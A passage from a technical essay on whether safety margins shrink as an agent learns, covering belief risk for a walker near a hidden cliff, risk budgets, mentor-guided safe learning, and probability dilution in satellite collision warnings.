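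Readings can also get worse too quickly for s to shrink to zero. If the error has standard deviation 2 on the first reading and doubles with each one after, every reading carries some information, but the total precision never exceeds 7/12 and s never falls below 1.31. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) gives an example in which Doob's theorem fails for observations that are independent but not identically distributed.

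Even with good data, the guarantee has exceptions, though the agent's initial belief gives them probability zero. Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, discusses the objection that the truth may be among them. For example, if a walker starts out certain that the cliff is at 12, no reading will ever raise the computed risk of a walk to 10, even if the cliff is at 8. Miller replies that when the unknown consists of finitely many numbers, a sensible initial belief, with positive density everywhere, limits the exceptions to a set of zero length or volume. He concedes that the theorem can't be used to show that the guarantee holds at any particular point, and that the exceptions can be far more extensive when the unknown is infinite-dimensional, such as the shape of a whole curve.

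The walker has one such exception even with a normal belief. If a equals θ exactly, the estimated position m keeps landing on either side of a, at distances comparable to s, so the belief risk never settles. After many readings, it is about equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. The initial belief gives this coincidence zero probability, but a walk that ends very close to the edge behaves almost the same way until s is small compared with the distance to the edge.

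### Evidence that flattens the curve

In the normal model, every reading steepens the risk curve by an amount that does not depend on the reading's value. Cook (2026), in *Does additional data always reduce posterior variance?*, points out that a very surprising value moves the mean further than an expected one but reduces the variance by the same amount. This can produce absurd results. If the walker's first reading places the cliff at −50, far behind the starting point, the formula moves the mean from 10 to −20 and makes the walker more confident. A sensible walker would suspect the rangefinder, but the model cannot represent that suspicion.

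On average, evidence can't flatten the steepest part of the curve under any belief with a bounded density. The density at any fixed point, which is the slope of F there, is a martingale by the same cancellation as for risk. At the point where the present density is highest, the expected future density therefore equals the present one. Each future belief's highest density is at least as great as its density at that point, so the expected steepest slope can't be lower than the present one. Evidence also can't increase variance on average, and *Uncertainty and the Conditional Variance* (Chen, van Eeden and Zidek, 2010) shows that the expected reduction equals the variance of the updated mean.

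A single observation can still flatten the curve. According to Chen and colleagues, this can happen when most of the probability is concentrated in a narrow range and the rest is spread broadly somewhere else. Suppose the walker has a map and is 99% sure that it shows the right place. If it does, the cliff's position is normal with mean 10 and standard deviation 0.2; if not, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation 2. The steepest slope is close to 2.0. A rangefinder with an error of 1 then gives a reading of 5. This reading is about 76,000 times as probable under the wrong map as under the right one, so the probability that the map is wrong rises from 1% to 99.9%. The new belief is nearly normal, with mean 5 and standard deviation 0.89, and its steepest slope is 0.45.

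Although the curve is flatter after this reading, the belief risk of a walk to 8 rises from 0.9% to 99.8%. The average result still holds because such readings are rare. The slope has about a 99% chance of rising slightly, to 2.03, which outweighs the 1% chance of a large fall.

Evidence can flatten the risk curve even without two competing maps. Suppose θ is the fraction of a path that lies before the edge, and someone drops a stone at a random, unseen point along the path and hears whether it lands on the ground. Cook's analysis applies if the starting belief is a beta distribution, the standard choice for an unknown fraction. A landing always reduces the variance if the initial odds against it are 2 to 1 or less, but may increase it if the odds are longer. Under a beta(1, 10) belief, which puts the edge near the start of the path with odds of 10 to 1 against a landing, one landing raises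 the variance by 55% and lowers the curve's steepest slope from 10 to 4.3 per path length. According to a reader's comment under Cook's article, a small update raises uncertainty when it shifts the belief toward its longer tail.

The curve can also flatten because the cliff moves. Suppose erosion shifts the edge between readings by a random amount with standard deviation 0.5. Old readings gradually become less informative, and with an error of 2 per reading, s levels off at about 0.94 just after each reading. For states that change suddenly, *Learning in Volatile Environments* (2019) shows that exact Bayesian inference trades off keeping old observations against forgetting them, and that a surprise shifts the balance toward forgetting. After a landslide that may have moved the edge, the walker's earlier readings would likewise count for less.

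### Randomness that data cannot remove

Now add wind, which shifts the walker's stopping point by a normal random amount with mean zero and standard deviation τ. The state risk is no longer a jump but Φ((a − θ)/τ). Averaging it over the belief about θ adds the two variances:

F(a) = Φ((a − m)/√(s² + τ²)).

The steepest slope is 1/√(2π(s² + τ²)). As readings drive s toward zero, it approaches

1/(τ√(2π)).

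With τ = 0.5, the slope is 0.19 at s = 2 and 0.74 at s = 0.2, and it never exceeds 0.80. For the earlier walker in clear weather, who faced gusts with τ = 2, the slope is at its limit of 0.20.

The risk of a fixed walk then has a limit strictly between 0 and 1. With the cliff at 10 and τ = 0.5, the belief risk of a walk to 9 tends to 2.3%. This is consistent with Lévy's law because the readings reveal θ but not the coming gust, so they never determine whether the walker will fall.

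Chen and colleagues split the variance of an uncertain outcome accordingly. For a fall whose state risk is r, the variance is

E[r(1 − r)] + var(r),

where the first term comes from chance and the second from ignorance. Without wind the first term is zero. Their own example is a die that may be loaded. Someone who considers every probability of rolling a one equally likely starts with a variance of 9/36, of which 6/36 is chance and 3/36 ignorance. If the die is fair, repeated tosses bring the ignorance to zero and the chance to 5/36.

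A model that treats random variation as uncertainty about a fixed quantity will therefore go wrong as data arrive. Chen and colleagues describe an analyst who models measurements at several sites and attributes all the correlation between them to a shared baseline of unknown level. As the data determine the baseline more precisely, the predicted correlation vanishes, although the real correlation may come from weather that affects all the sites. The walker could make the same mistake by treating variation caused by wind as uncertainty about θ. Once enough readings had reduced s to 0.2 around a mean of 10, the walker would calculate a risk of 0.003% for a walk to 9.2. With gusts of standard deviation 0.5, the correct risk is 6.9%.

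## Does the safety margin disappear?

A walk fixed in advance becomes safer or more dangerous as readings come in, but a walker who can choose again after the readings usually goes further. Suppose 99 readings reduce the standard deviation s of the walker's belief about the cliff's position from 2 to 0.2 and leave the mean at 10. Under a risk limit δ of 1%, the longest permitted walk is 10 − 2.33s, which grows from 5.35 to 9.53. The walker now stops less than half a unit short of the cliff's estimated position, compared with nearly five units before the readings. Whether the safety margin has disappeared depends on what counts as the margin.

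### Four margins

When s falls from 2 to 0.2, the distance margin, 2.33s, shrinks tenfold, from 4.65 to 0.47. The certified step, which is the largest change of action that a Lipschitz bound on belief risk shows to be within the limit, also shrinks tenfold. The slope of F never exceeds 0.4/s, so from an action with almost no risk, a change of up to 2.5δs can't push the risk over the limit. That is 0.05 units when s is 2 and 0.005 when s is 0.2. Both steps are far shorter than the limit permits, because the bound uses the curve's steepest slope everywhere, even where the curve is nearly flat.

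The unused risk is δ − F(a), the part of the limit that the chosen action leaves unused. It is zero for a walker who goes as far as the limit allows, whether before or after the readings. The true distance to the cliff, θ − a, determines whether the walker falls, but the walker can't compute it.

| | s = 2, walk to the limit | s = 0.2, same walk as before | s = 0.2, walk to the new limit |
|---|---|---|---|
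| Action a | 5.35 | 5.35 | 9.53 |
| Distance margin | 4.65 | 4.65 | 0.47 |
| Certified step from an almost riskless action | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Belief risk | 1% | almost 0 | 1% |
| Unused risk | 0 | almost 1% | 0 |
| True distance if the cliff is at 9.7 | 4.35 | 4.35 | 0.17 |
| True distance if the cliff is at 9.5 | 4.15 | 4.15 | −0.03 (a fall) |

A walker who stays at 5.35 after the readings keeps the whole distance margin and gains almost 1% of unused risk. One who moves to 9.53 walks farther but gives up both. The walker can't always go farther, because the readings usually shift the mean as well. In 1.8% of cases the new limit is below 5.35, and the walker has to stop earlier than planned.

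If the walker's model is right, a single walk to 9.53 after the readings is exactly as safe as a single walk to 5.35 before them. But an error that the model leaves out can add much more risk after the readings. Overshooting the limit by half a unit raises the risk from 1% to 1.9% before the readings, and from 1% to 57% after them.

### The argument and its premises

The argument that learning destroys the margin has three premises:

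- The gradual rise of belief risk comes only from ignorance about the cliff.
- Evidence removes that ignorance.
- The agent always moves up to the risk limit.

If all three hold, the agent ends up arbitrarily close to the edge, and its risk curve is almost a jump. They hold for the walker in the fog if the walker has good readings and a reason to go further, but each can fail in other settings.

When the cliff is sharp and the agent moves exactly, the risk rises gradually only because the agent is uncertain where the cliff is. If wind or clumsiness shifts the stopping point by a random amount with standard deviation τ, the distance margin is 2.33√(s² + τ²), and no amount of evidence brings it below 2.33τ. With τ = 0.5, the margin falls from 4.80 to 1.25 as s goes from 2 to 0.2, and approaches 1.16 as s shrinks further. Counting inexact steps as part of the risk also remedies the half-unit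 slip, because the walker then keeps a margin for them however well they know the cliff.

Evidence may also fail to remove all of the uncertainty. With the rangefinder that has an unknown constant offset, s never falls below 0.89, which leaves a distance margin of 2.08. When erosion keeps moving the edge, s levels off at 0.94 and the margin at about 2.19. But a walker whose model omits the offset or the erosion will compute an ever smaller s and move up to the edge.

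The premise that the agent moves up to the limit is an assumption about what the agent wants. A walker who only needs to reach a hut at 5 gains nothing by going to 9.53, and the readings reduce the risk of the trip to the hut from 0.6% to practically zero. Even a walker who always prefers a longer walk need not keep taking a 1% risk. Suppose a walker earns a points for surviving a walk of length a, loses 69 points for a fall, and has no risk limit. The best walk is 5.35 units long with a 1% risk at s = 2, and 9.36 units long with a 0.07% risk at s = 0.2. The walker stops at a lower risk at s = 0.2 because each extra bit of distance adds more risk near the edge of the steeper curve.

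Under a fixed limit, by contrast, an agent that cares only about distance has no reason to prefer a risk of 0.07% to one of 0.99%. The constant 1% risk therefore results from the rule. The distance margin shrinks for both walkers, but the walk gets safer for the one who weighs falls against distance.

### The cost of repetition

A constant risk matters more when the agent decides many times. Suppose the walker makes N decisions, takes new readings between them, counts every safe return as evidence and always goes as far as the limit allows. At each decision, the probability of falling, given everything observed so far, is exactly δ. As with any constant risk per step, the chance of surviving all N decisions is

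(1 − δ)ᴺ.

At δ = 1%, the chance of survival is again 37% for N = 100, and half of the walkers will have fallen by the 69th decision. Better evidence lets the walker go further each time but doesn't improve the chance of survival, because the formula contains neither s nor the number of readings.

The result is easy to check with a uniform belief. Suppose the cliff is equally likely to be anywhere between 6 and 14, and each walk goes 1% of the way into the range where the cliff could still be. The first walk is then 6.08 units long. After a safe return, the cliff must be between 6.08 and 14, and the next walk goes 1% of the way into that range. The hundredth walk is 11.07 units long. The walker survives it only if the cliff lies beyond 11.07, which had a probability of 37% at the start.

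A walker who keeps returning to 5.35 faces a total risk of 1%, however often they go. The total risk grows if they instead advance to the new limit after each success. A walker who ignores the evidence from having survived and relies on the readings alone will also fall eventually if the decisions never end, because by the law of the iterated logarithm the error of the estimate exceeds 2.33 standard deviations infinitely often.

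### Limits that cap the total

The simplest remedy is to tighten the limit with each decision so that the limits have a finite sum. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the sum of the limits bounds the total risk. The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, so a limit of 0.6%/k² on the kth decision keeps the total risk below 1%, even over infinitely many decisions.

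In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut apply the same calculation to the agent that may abstain. The agent groups similar inputs into bins and estimates the average reward of acting in each. In any given round, each estimate has at most a 1/T³ chance of falling outside its confidence interval, where T is the total number of rounds. At most T² combinations of bin and round matter, so the chance that any estimate ever falls outside its interval is at most 1/T. For a thousand rounds, the bound is one in a billion for each estimate in each round and one in a thousand overall. The intervals widen only with the square root of the logarithm of T, so going from a thousand rounds to a million makes them about 40% wider for the same number of observations.

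Adding up the limits is wasteful when all the decisions depend on the same unknown cliff, since the errors overlap. A time-uniform confidence bound avoids some of the waste by holding at every moment at once. For each possible position of the cliff, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and makes fair bets that the readings will not fit that position. If the position is the true one, the gambler's fortune is a martingale that never goes below zero, so it has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. The walker rejects every position against which the gambler has reached 100, and stops short of all the others. For readings with error 2, one such betting scheme puts the bound below the average of n readings by

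(2/n) · √((n + 1)(ln(n + 1) + 2 ln 100)).

The table compares the distance margins under the three rules when the walker takes one reading before each decision. It leaves out the evidence from survival.

| Rule | 1st decision | 10th | 100th | 1,000th | Total risk if decisions never end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant limit of 1% | 3.29 | 1.40 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Limit of 0.61%/k² | 3.55 | 2.32 | 0.97 | 0.36 | at most 1% |
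| Time-uniform 1% bound | 8.90 | 2.26 | 0.75 | 0.25 | at most 1% |

The distance margin goes to zero under all three rules, but two of them still cap the total risk at 1% forever. A margin can therefore shrink to zero and still provide lasting safety, provided it shrinks slowly enough relative to s. To stay under the cap, the walker gives up between a quarter and half a unit of distance at the hundredth decision. The time-uniform bound is wide at first because it doesn't use the walker's initial belief.

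This small loss depends on the thin tails of the normal distribution. Under the 0.61%/k² rule, the risk limit at the hundredth decision is about 6 in 10 million. The length of the walk then depends on the shape of the belief that far into the tail, where hardly any data can test it.

### Restating the limit

An agent could instead apply a single limit to the whole mission. This works if the agent plans once and follows the plan, but not if it replans after each decision and applies the same limit to the rest of the mission.

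Suppose the limit on the probability of ever falling is 1%. A plan to take a 1% risk now and none later satisfies it. After surviving the first decision, the walker applies the limit afresh to the rest of the mission, so it can make the same plan again. The chance of surviving a hundred such decisions is once more 37%, although each plan had a 99% chance of success when the walker made it.

Restating the limit can also make it too strict. Suppose a walker will receive a weather report before a crossing. The report is good nine times in ten, and the crossing then carries no risk. If the report is bad, the risk is 10%. A plan to cross in either case has a total risk of 1%, which is within the limit. But once a bad report arrives, the risk is 10%, so the same limit rules out the crossing.

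Control theorists call this effect time inconsistency. The plan that was best at the start is no longer the best, or even permissible, when the agent reconsiders it later. *Dynamic Consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control Problems* (Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues, 2010) traces it to missing information. In an ordinary control problem, the agent needs to know only the present state to choose well from then on. A constraint on a probability also involves outcomes that did not happen, so the present state is no longer enough.

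Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, give an example in which a risk constraint leads to strange behaviour. An agent incurs a cost of 0 or 10 in the first stage, with equal probability, and must keep the variance of its total cost below 25. If it always incurs 10 in the second stage, the total is 10 or 20 and the variance is exactly 25, which violates the constraint. The agent can satisfy the constraint by incurring 20 in the second stage if the first stage cost nothing, and 10 otherwise. The total is then always 20 and the variance is zero. But when the first stage costs nothing, the agent incurs an extra 10 in the second only to satisfy a constraint on outcomes that can no longer occur.

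A risk budget prevents both the renewal and the needless refusal, because the agent carries the remaining allowance forward instead of resetting it. If the budget is r and the agent survives a decision with risk ε, the budget for the rest of the mission becomes

(r − ε)/(1 − ε).

After using 0.4 percentage points of its 1% risk allowance, the agent has 0.602% left. This is slightly more than 0.6% because the remainder is divided by 1 − ε, since the agent will need it only if it has survived.

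The allowance can depend on the news the agent receives, as long as its average does not rise. In the crossing example, the agent can set an allowance of 10% for a bad report and zero for a good one, which averages 1%. Chow and Pavone build this into their planner. At each step, it chooses an action and a threshold for every possible next state. The risk of the action plus the risk assigned to those thresholds may not exceed the current threshold. These plans remain optimal when the agent reconsiders them with the threshold it has carried forward.

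In 2010, Carpentier and colleagues restored time consistency by treating the whole probability distribution of the state as the state, which usually makes the problem too large to solve. Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara (2022), in *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation*, need only one extra number for each constraint. This number can change at each step, but its expected change must be zero. To limit the probability of catastrophe, the number must end at 1 or more in every outcome with a catastrophe and at 0 or more in every other. Its average at the end equals its starting value, so the probability of catastrophe can't exceed that starting value. They demonstrate the method on managing a dam.

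A consistent plan can still include unacceptable decisions. The carried-over budget allows the walker to set out knowing that the crossing has a 10% risk, because a good report would have made it safe. Someone who objects can have the original plan also limit the risk after each possible report, but the walker will then make fewer crossings.

A budget also makes the order of learning and acting matter. A walker who uses the whole 1% on a first walk to 5.35 may afterwards only repeat that walk or take shorter ones. Even if later readings reduce s to 0.2, a walk to 9 would still carry a risk of about 3 in 10 million, and no budget is left for it. The walker should have taken the readings first or kept part of the budget.

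### Learning from a mentor

All of these rules require the agent to compute its belief risk. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that never learns the probability of catastrophe and can only ask a mentor what to do. One of their examples is a human doctor who supervises AI doctors.

In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input x and either takes an action or asks the mentor, who shows the action they would take. The payoff μ(x, y) of action y is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given no catastrophe so far, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want the worst-case expected regret to go to zero as T grows, and the agent to ask for help in a shrinking share of the rounds.

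This is much stricter than the usual goal in learning theory, which is for the average loss per round to go to zero. An agent whose risk per round is 1/√T over T rounds meets that goal, but with T = 10,000 its risk is 1% per round, and it almost certainly causes a catastrophe before the end.

The central assumption, local generalization, lets the agent carry knowledge from one input to a similar one. If πᵐ(x) is the mentor's action for input x, then for some constant L and all inputs x and x′,

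|μ(x, πᵐ(x)) − μ(x, πᵐ(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

Following the mentor's advice for a slightly different input changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the inputs.

The assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor can follow any policy consistent with it, every algorithm that asks the mentor in a vanishing share of rounds has a worst-case regret that tends to 1. In the worst case, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe even though the mentor is certain to avoid one. Their proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other becomes slightly risky toward the middle. The safe action varies at random from section to section, so asking in one section gives the agent no information about the others.

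The number of sections is much larger than the number of questions but much smaller than T. Suppose L = 1 and the agent has a million rounds, 100 questions and 10,000 sections. It has to guess in at least 99% of the sections. Each wrong guess adds a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and half that on average. But the agent makes about 495,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 4 in a million. Even though risk changes gradually with the input everywhere, catastrophe is nearly certain because the small risks accumulate over so many mistakes.

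The positive result requires the mentor's policy to come from a known class that is simple enough to learn. One version requires the class to have a finite VC dimension (a measure of how many arbitrary patterns of actions its policies can produce) and the inputs not to be too concentrated in any small region. The other lets an adversary choose the inputs but requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition on the class.

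The algorithm has two parts. The first keeps a weight for each candidate policy. With a small probability, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weights of the policies that disagree with the answer, which limits how often the agent departs from the mentor. The second measures the distance from the current input to the nearest one for which the mentor has already endorsed the proposed action, and asks for help if that distance exceeds a threshold. By local generalization, the loss from a mistake within the threshold is at most L times the threshold.

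Multiplying the number of mistakes by the cost of each gives the guarantee. For inputs with n dimensions and a policy class of dimension d, the expected regret is at most of the order of

(dL/σ) · T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T,

where a smaller σ means more concentrated inputs. The number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), apart from logarithms and a factor for the spread of the inputs. For one dimension and a million rounds, the power of T in the regret is 0.01. For ten dimensions it is 0.52, so the result says little about complicated inputs until T is astronomically large.

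The bound is proportional to the constant L. The algorithm doesn't need L as an input, but a larger L weakens the guarantee. Ignoring the logarithm, if L doubles, the agent needs 8 times as many rounds to get the same bound in one dimension, and about 2 million times as many in ten.

### Local generalization at a cliff

At a sharp cliff, each payoff is 1 minus the state risk, so it is either 0 or 1. If the mentor's action changes at some input and the wrong action there is fatal, the payoff jumps by 1 over an arbitrarily small distance, and no finite L exists. Plaut and colleagues prove that this can be ruinous. In their example, the mentor takes a special action only when the input falls in one secret interval, and any departure from the mentor is fatal. This class of policies has finite VC dimension, so it is easy to learn when mistakes do little harm. But an agent that asks too rarely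 will probably miss the interval, and its regret again tends to 1.

The next calculations apply Plaut and colleagues' definition of local generalization to distance margins and belief risk, which their paper does not discuss. Consider a mentor who can see the cliff at position x and always stops at least half a unit short of it. The payoff of a fixed walk still jumps from 1 to 0 as the cliff moves. But if the agent copies the mentor's walk for a cliff at x′, it can fall only if x′ is more than half a unit beyond x. Local generalization therefore holds with L = 2. In general, L is 1 divided by the mentor's distance margin, so a margin one tenth the size makes the guarantee ten times weaker.

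The example also resolves an inconsistency in the 2024 paper. The main text presents Lipschitz payoffs as following from local generalization under an optimal mentor. The appendix proves the converse, that if payoffs have Lipschitz constant L and the mentor is optimal, local generalization holds with constant 2L. Only the appendix can be right, because local generalization holds in the cautious mentor example even though the payoffs jump.

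If the agent can't see the boundary, the natural payoff is 1 minus the belief risk, and the input has to describe the belief. Suppose that each round a walker meets a new crevasse and has to pass it on one side. Going left is fatal if a hidden number θ is negative, and going right is fatal if θ is positive. The walker and the mentor both have an estimate m of θ with standard deviation s, and the mentor chooses the side that is more likely to be safe. Near m = 0, choosing the other side adds about 0.8|m|/s to the risk. Local generalization therefore holds with a constant of 0.8/s, which is 0.4 when s is 2 and 4 when s is 0.2. This constant is twice the payoffs' steepest slope of 0.4/s, which matches the 2L in the appendix.

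The assumption holds for belief risks as long as s stays above some positive value, but evidence raises L in the same proportion as it steepens the risk curve. If better instruments make s shrink in proportion to 1/√T, then L grows as √T, while the other factor in the one-dimensional bound falls only as T^(−1/3) log T. The bound then increases with T and soon exceeds 1, and beyond that it guarantees nothing. The bound shrinks toward zero only if L grows more slowly than T^(1/3)/log T.

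The agent can do well even when the bound is useless. In the crevasse example, it could match the mentor's choice every time, whatever s is, by asking whenever an estimate lies between the highest one for which the mentor has gone right and the lowest one for which the mentor has gone left. If the estimates are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, it would need only about 27 questions in a million rounds. This works because the mentor's choice changes at a single point, unlike in the secret interval example. Even copying the mentor perfectly doesn't guarantee safety, since the mentor's own risk is 50% at m = 0.

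In the follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues defend local generalization with the example of a spot on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk rises abruptly above 3 mm, they concede that the assumption may fail when similarity is measured by size, but they argue that a better description of the spots would treat the two as dissimilar. They add that the agent doesn't need that description, only a way to measure how far a new case is from earlier ones. That measure would still have to place the two spots at least 1/L apart if the risk jumps from 0 to 1. Whoever supplies it must already know roughly where the risk jumps, so the difficulty shifts to measuring similarity. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is a major open problem, and they list full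 observability of the state among the assumptions they would like to relax.

The follow-up extends the guarantee to agents whose actions change what happens next, including irreversibly. The gap between the mentor's total reward and the agent's grows more slowly than T and is again proportional to L. The assumption is stronger here because it applies to the probabilities of the next state and measures their difference in total variation. If movement is deterministic and two actions lead to different places, the total variation distance between their results is 1, even when both places are safe. If the mentor switches from one action to the other within a continuum of states, no finite L satisfies the assumption, and the mentor's distance margin no longer helps. Some randomness in the movement can restore the assumption, just as wind kept the risk curve from becoming a jump.

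Liaw and Plaut's abstaining agent has no mentor and depends on smoothness even more directly. It must know L in advance to bound how much the reward can vary within a bin before it rules out the whole bin as harmful. The reward can fall without limit far from familiar inputs but only gradually near them, so the smoothness assumption rules out a sudden drop next to a familiar input. Liaw and Plaut leave unsolved the cases of rewards that are not smooth and traps the agent can never escape.

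## Low computed risk from poor data: satellite collision warnings

Poor data make the walker in the fog more cautious. If the cliff's estimated position is 10, a walk to 5.35 has a belief risk of 1% when the belief's standard deviation is 2, and 41% when it is 20. The risk rises because every point beyond the edge is fatal. When the hazard is small compared with the uncertainty, poor data can lower the computed risk instead. Satellite operators face this problem whenever another object is due to pass close by, and statisticians disagree about whether a low computed probability of collision is a reason to feel safe.

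### From tracking data to a probability

In a conjunction, or close pass between two objects in orbit, the objects usually pass so fast that their relative motion is practically a straight line. Analysts therefore study the encounter in the plane perpendicular to that line. One satellite is at the centre of the plane, and the other object will cross the plane at a single point, which is the hidden state. The objects collide if that point is within R of the centre, where R is their combined radius. The true probability of collision is therefore either 0 or 1, as Elkantassi and Davison note in *Space Oddity?* (2021).

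Tracking data give an estimate of the crossing point. Let D be its distance from the centre, and suppose that the error is normally distributed with standard deviation S in every direction. (Real errors are often much larger in the direction of motion.) Operators centre a normal distribution on the estimated point and compute how much of its probability lies within R of the centre. When R is small compared with S, the answer is close to

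p = (R²/2S²) · exp(−D²/2S²).

The first factor is the area of the collision circle times the belief's peak density. The second adjusts for the circle's distance from that peak. In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, Hejduk, Snow and Newman (2019) trace the method to work for the Space Shuttle in 1992. Operators typically act when p exceeds 1 in 10,000.

Suppose D is greater than R, so the estimate is a miss. If S is very small, p is close to zero because the data clearly show that the objects will miss. As S grows, p rises, peaks near S = D/√2, and then falls because the belief spreads over an area much larger than the circle. Engineers call this fall "probability dilution". If D is smaller than R, the estimate is a hit, and p only falls as S grows.

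For a given S, p is highest when the estimate is exactly at the centre. The quantity D²/2S² for a normal error in two dimensions has an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the probability outside the circle is exp(−R²/2S²). The highest possible value of p is therefore

1 − exp(−R²/2S²).

At S/R = 10, this is 0.5%, so the operator is 99.5% confident that the two objects will miss even when the estimate puts them on a perfect collision course.

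Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025), in *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*, attribute the rise and fall in the impact probability of asteroid 2024 YR4 to the same effect. The probability does not always fall in time to help. When NASA's TIMED satellite, which cannot manoeuvre, passed the defunct Cosmos 2221, the computed collision probability kept rising until the closest approach, although they did not collide.

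### How many collisions go unnoticed

Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem*, asked how often an operator would get a warning if a collision was coming. In a head-on collision, the true crossing point is at the centre, so D²/2S² again has an exponential distribution, and exp(−D²/2S²) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The operator's p is then roughly its highest possible value multiplied by this random fraction, so the chance that p stays below a threshold is roughly the threshold divided by that highest value.

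With a threshold of 4.4 in 10,000, the operator detects 91.2% of head-on collisions at S/R = 10 and 64.8% at S/R = 20. Once S/R exceeds about 33.7, the operator detects none of them, because p stays below the threshold whatever the estimate.

Carpenter and colleagues simulated a head-on collision with S = 100 m and R = 10 m. Of 10,000 simulated estimates, 2% gave a p below 1 in 10,000, as the formula predicts. This miss rate is 200 times the 1 in 10,000 that someone would expect if they took the threshold to be the chance of wrongly dismissing a collision.

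The table uses R = 10 m. Its second column is for an estimated miss distance of 100 m.

| S | p if D = 100 m | Highest possible p | Share of head-on collisions with p below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 3 in 10 billion | 20% | 0.02% |
| 30 m | 0.024% | 5.4% | 0.2% |
| 71 m | 0.37% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 200 m | 0.11% | 0.12% | 8% |
| 1,000 m | 0.005% | 0.005% | 100% |

Noise also tends to make the objects look farther apart than they are, because more of the positions around the true one are farther from the other object than closer to it. Elkantassi and Davison show that the average of D² exceeds the true squared distance by 2S² when the errors have the same spread in both directions.

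Dilution makes belief risk so smooth that a margin based on that smoothness becomes useless. The steepest slope of p is about 0.3R²/S³, so multiplying the uncertainty by ten divides the slope by a thousand. At S = 1,000 m and D = 100 m, a Lipschitz bound with a risk limit of 1 in 10,000 would certify a step of more than 1.6 km in any direction. The operator could therefore move the satellite 100 m, directly into the estimated path of the other object, without breaking the rule.

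### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues argue that dilution is one case of a general problem. Their theorem applies to beliefs with a probability density, such as the normal belief about the crossing point. For any true state, and any confidence level and frequency below 100%, there is a false proposition that the agent will believe at least that strongly, at least that often.

The proof draws a small region around the true state. Suppose the chosen confidence and frequency are both 99%. The density of the agent's belief has a finite peak, which may vary with the data but is at or below some fixed ceiling for at least 99% of possible data sets. If the region's size multiplied by that ceiling is less than 1%, then in those cases the agent gives the region a probability below 1%. The agent is therefore more than 99% confident that the true state lies outside the region, even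 though it lies inside.

*The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, compares the proof to drawing a tiny circle around a bullet hole. Before the shot, anyone would have been nearly certain that the bullet would land outside that circle, and nobody finds this paradoxical. The comparison is fair to the theorem, which guarantees only that some such region exists, so the prover can draw it around the truth. But satellite operators can't choose the region. They need to judge whether the objects will miss, and the collision circle is small compared with their uncertainty.

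The proof also shows why false confidence and smoothness occur together. An upper bound on a belief's density limits both the slope of the walker's risk curve and the probability of any small region under that belief. For the satellites, this bound times the area of the collision circle is R²/(2S²), the first factor in p.

*False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (Martin, 2019) concludes that the problem comes from requiring the beliefs in a proposition and its opposite to add up to 1. Without that requirement, an operator with poor data could have little belief in either a collision or a miss. Martin is concerned with the common case in which no satisfactory prior is available, and says that anyone who has genuine prior information should use it.

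### Rules with a guaranteed detection rate

Balch and colleagues propose a rule in which the operator draws an ellipsoid around each object's estimated position, large enough to contain the true position with a known frequency, and manoeuvres if the two ellipsoids overlap. The rule does not use p. Objects about to collide are in practically the same place, so their ellipsoids must overlap if both contain their objects. The rule can therefore miss a collision only if at least one ellipsoid fails to contain its object. An ellipsoid that extends four standard deviations fails 0.113% of the time, which limits the miss rate to 0.227%. This limit holds however large the position errors are, provided the operator knows their size.

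Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, get a similar guarantee from the miss distance alone. Their confidence in a collision is the probability that objects passing exactly R apart would produce an estimated distance at least as large as the observed one. In their example, where R is 2, the estimated distance is 5 and S is 2.5, this confidence is 22%, whereas the usual calculation gives a collision probability of about 5%.

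Cunen and colleagues then simulated objects that barely collide, with a true distance of 1.99. As they increased the noise, the usual calculation gave more and more confidence in a miss. Their own method assigned more than 95% confidence to a miss in only 5% of the simulated data sets, at every noise level. They claim this protection only for statements about intervals, such as "the distance is greater than R". Martin counts their kind of distribution among the methods to which the theorem applies.

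The 22% is not the probability that the objects will collide. Carpenter and colleagues warn against reading their own closely related measure that way. Their measure is often between 10% and 50% several days before an encounter, which means that the data can't yet rule out a collision.

### The Bayesian reply

The detection rates are for encounters that will end in a collision. An operator who sees p = 0.5% does not know whether the encounter is one of these, and can reasonably ask how often encounters with this p end in a collision. If the prior and the error model are right, 0.5% of them do, however poor the data are.

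The usual calculation is Bayesian, with a flat prior that treats every crossing point in an infinite plane as equally likely. Elkantassi and Davison object that this in effect puts the other object infinitely far away. Carpenter and colleagues suggest a flat prior limited to the region that operators search for close encounters. The prior chance of a collision is then the area of the collision circle divided by the area of that region, typically about 1 in a million. They find that this limit usually changes p very little, but it matters when the data are extremely poor. At R = 10 m and S = 100 km, the infinite prior gives a p of at most 1 in 200 million, while the limited one gives about 1 in a million, as it should when the data contain almost no information.

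If a billion encounters have R = 10 m and crossing points spread evenly over a circle with a radius of 10 km, about 1,000 of them end in a collision. The table compares a threshold of 4.4 in 10,000 with an overlap rule, which warns whenever the estimated point is within 3S of the centre.

| Rule | S | Warnings | Collisions missed | Collisions among warnings |
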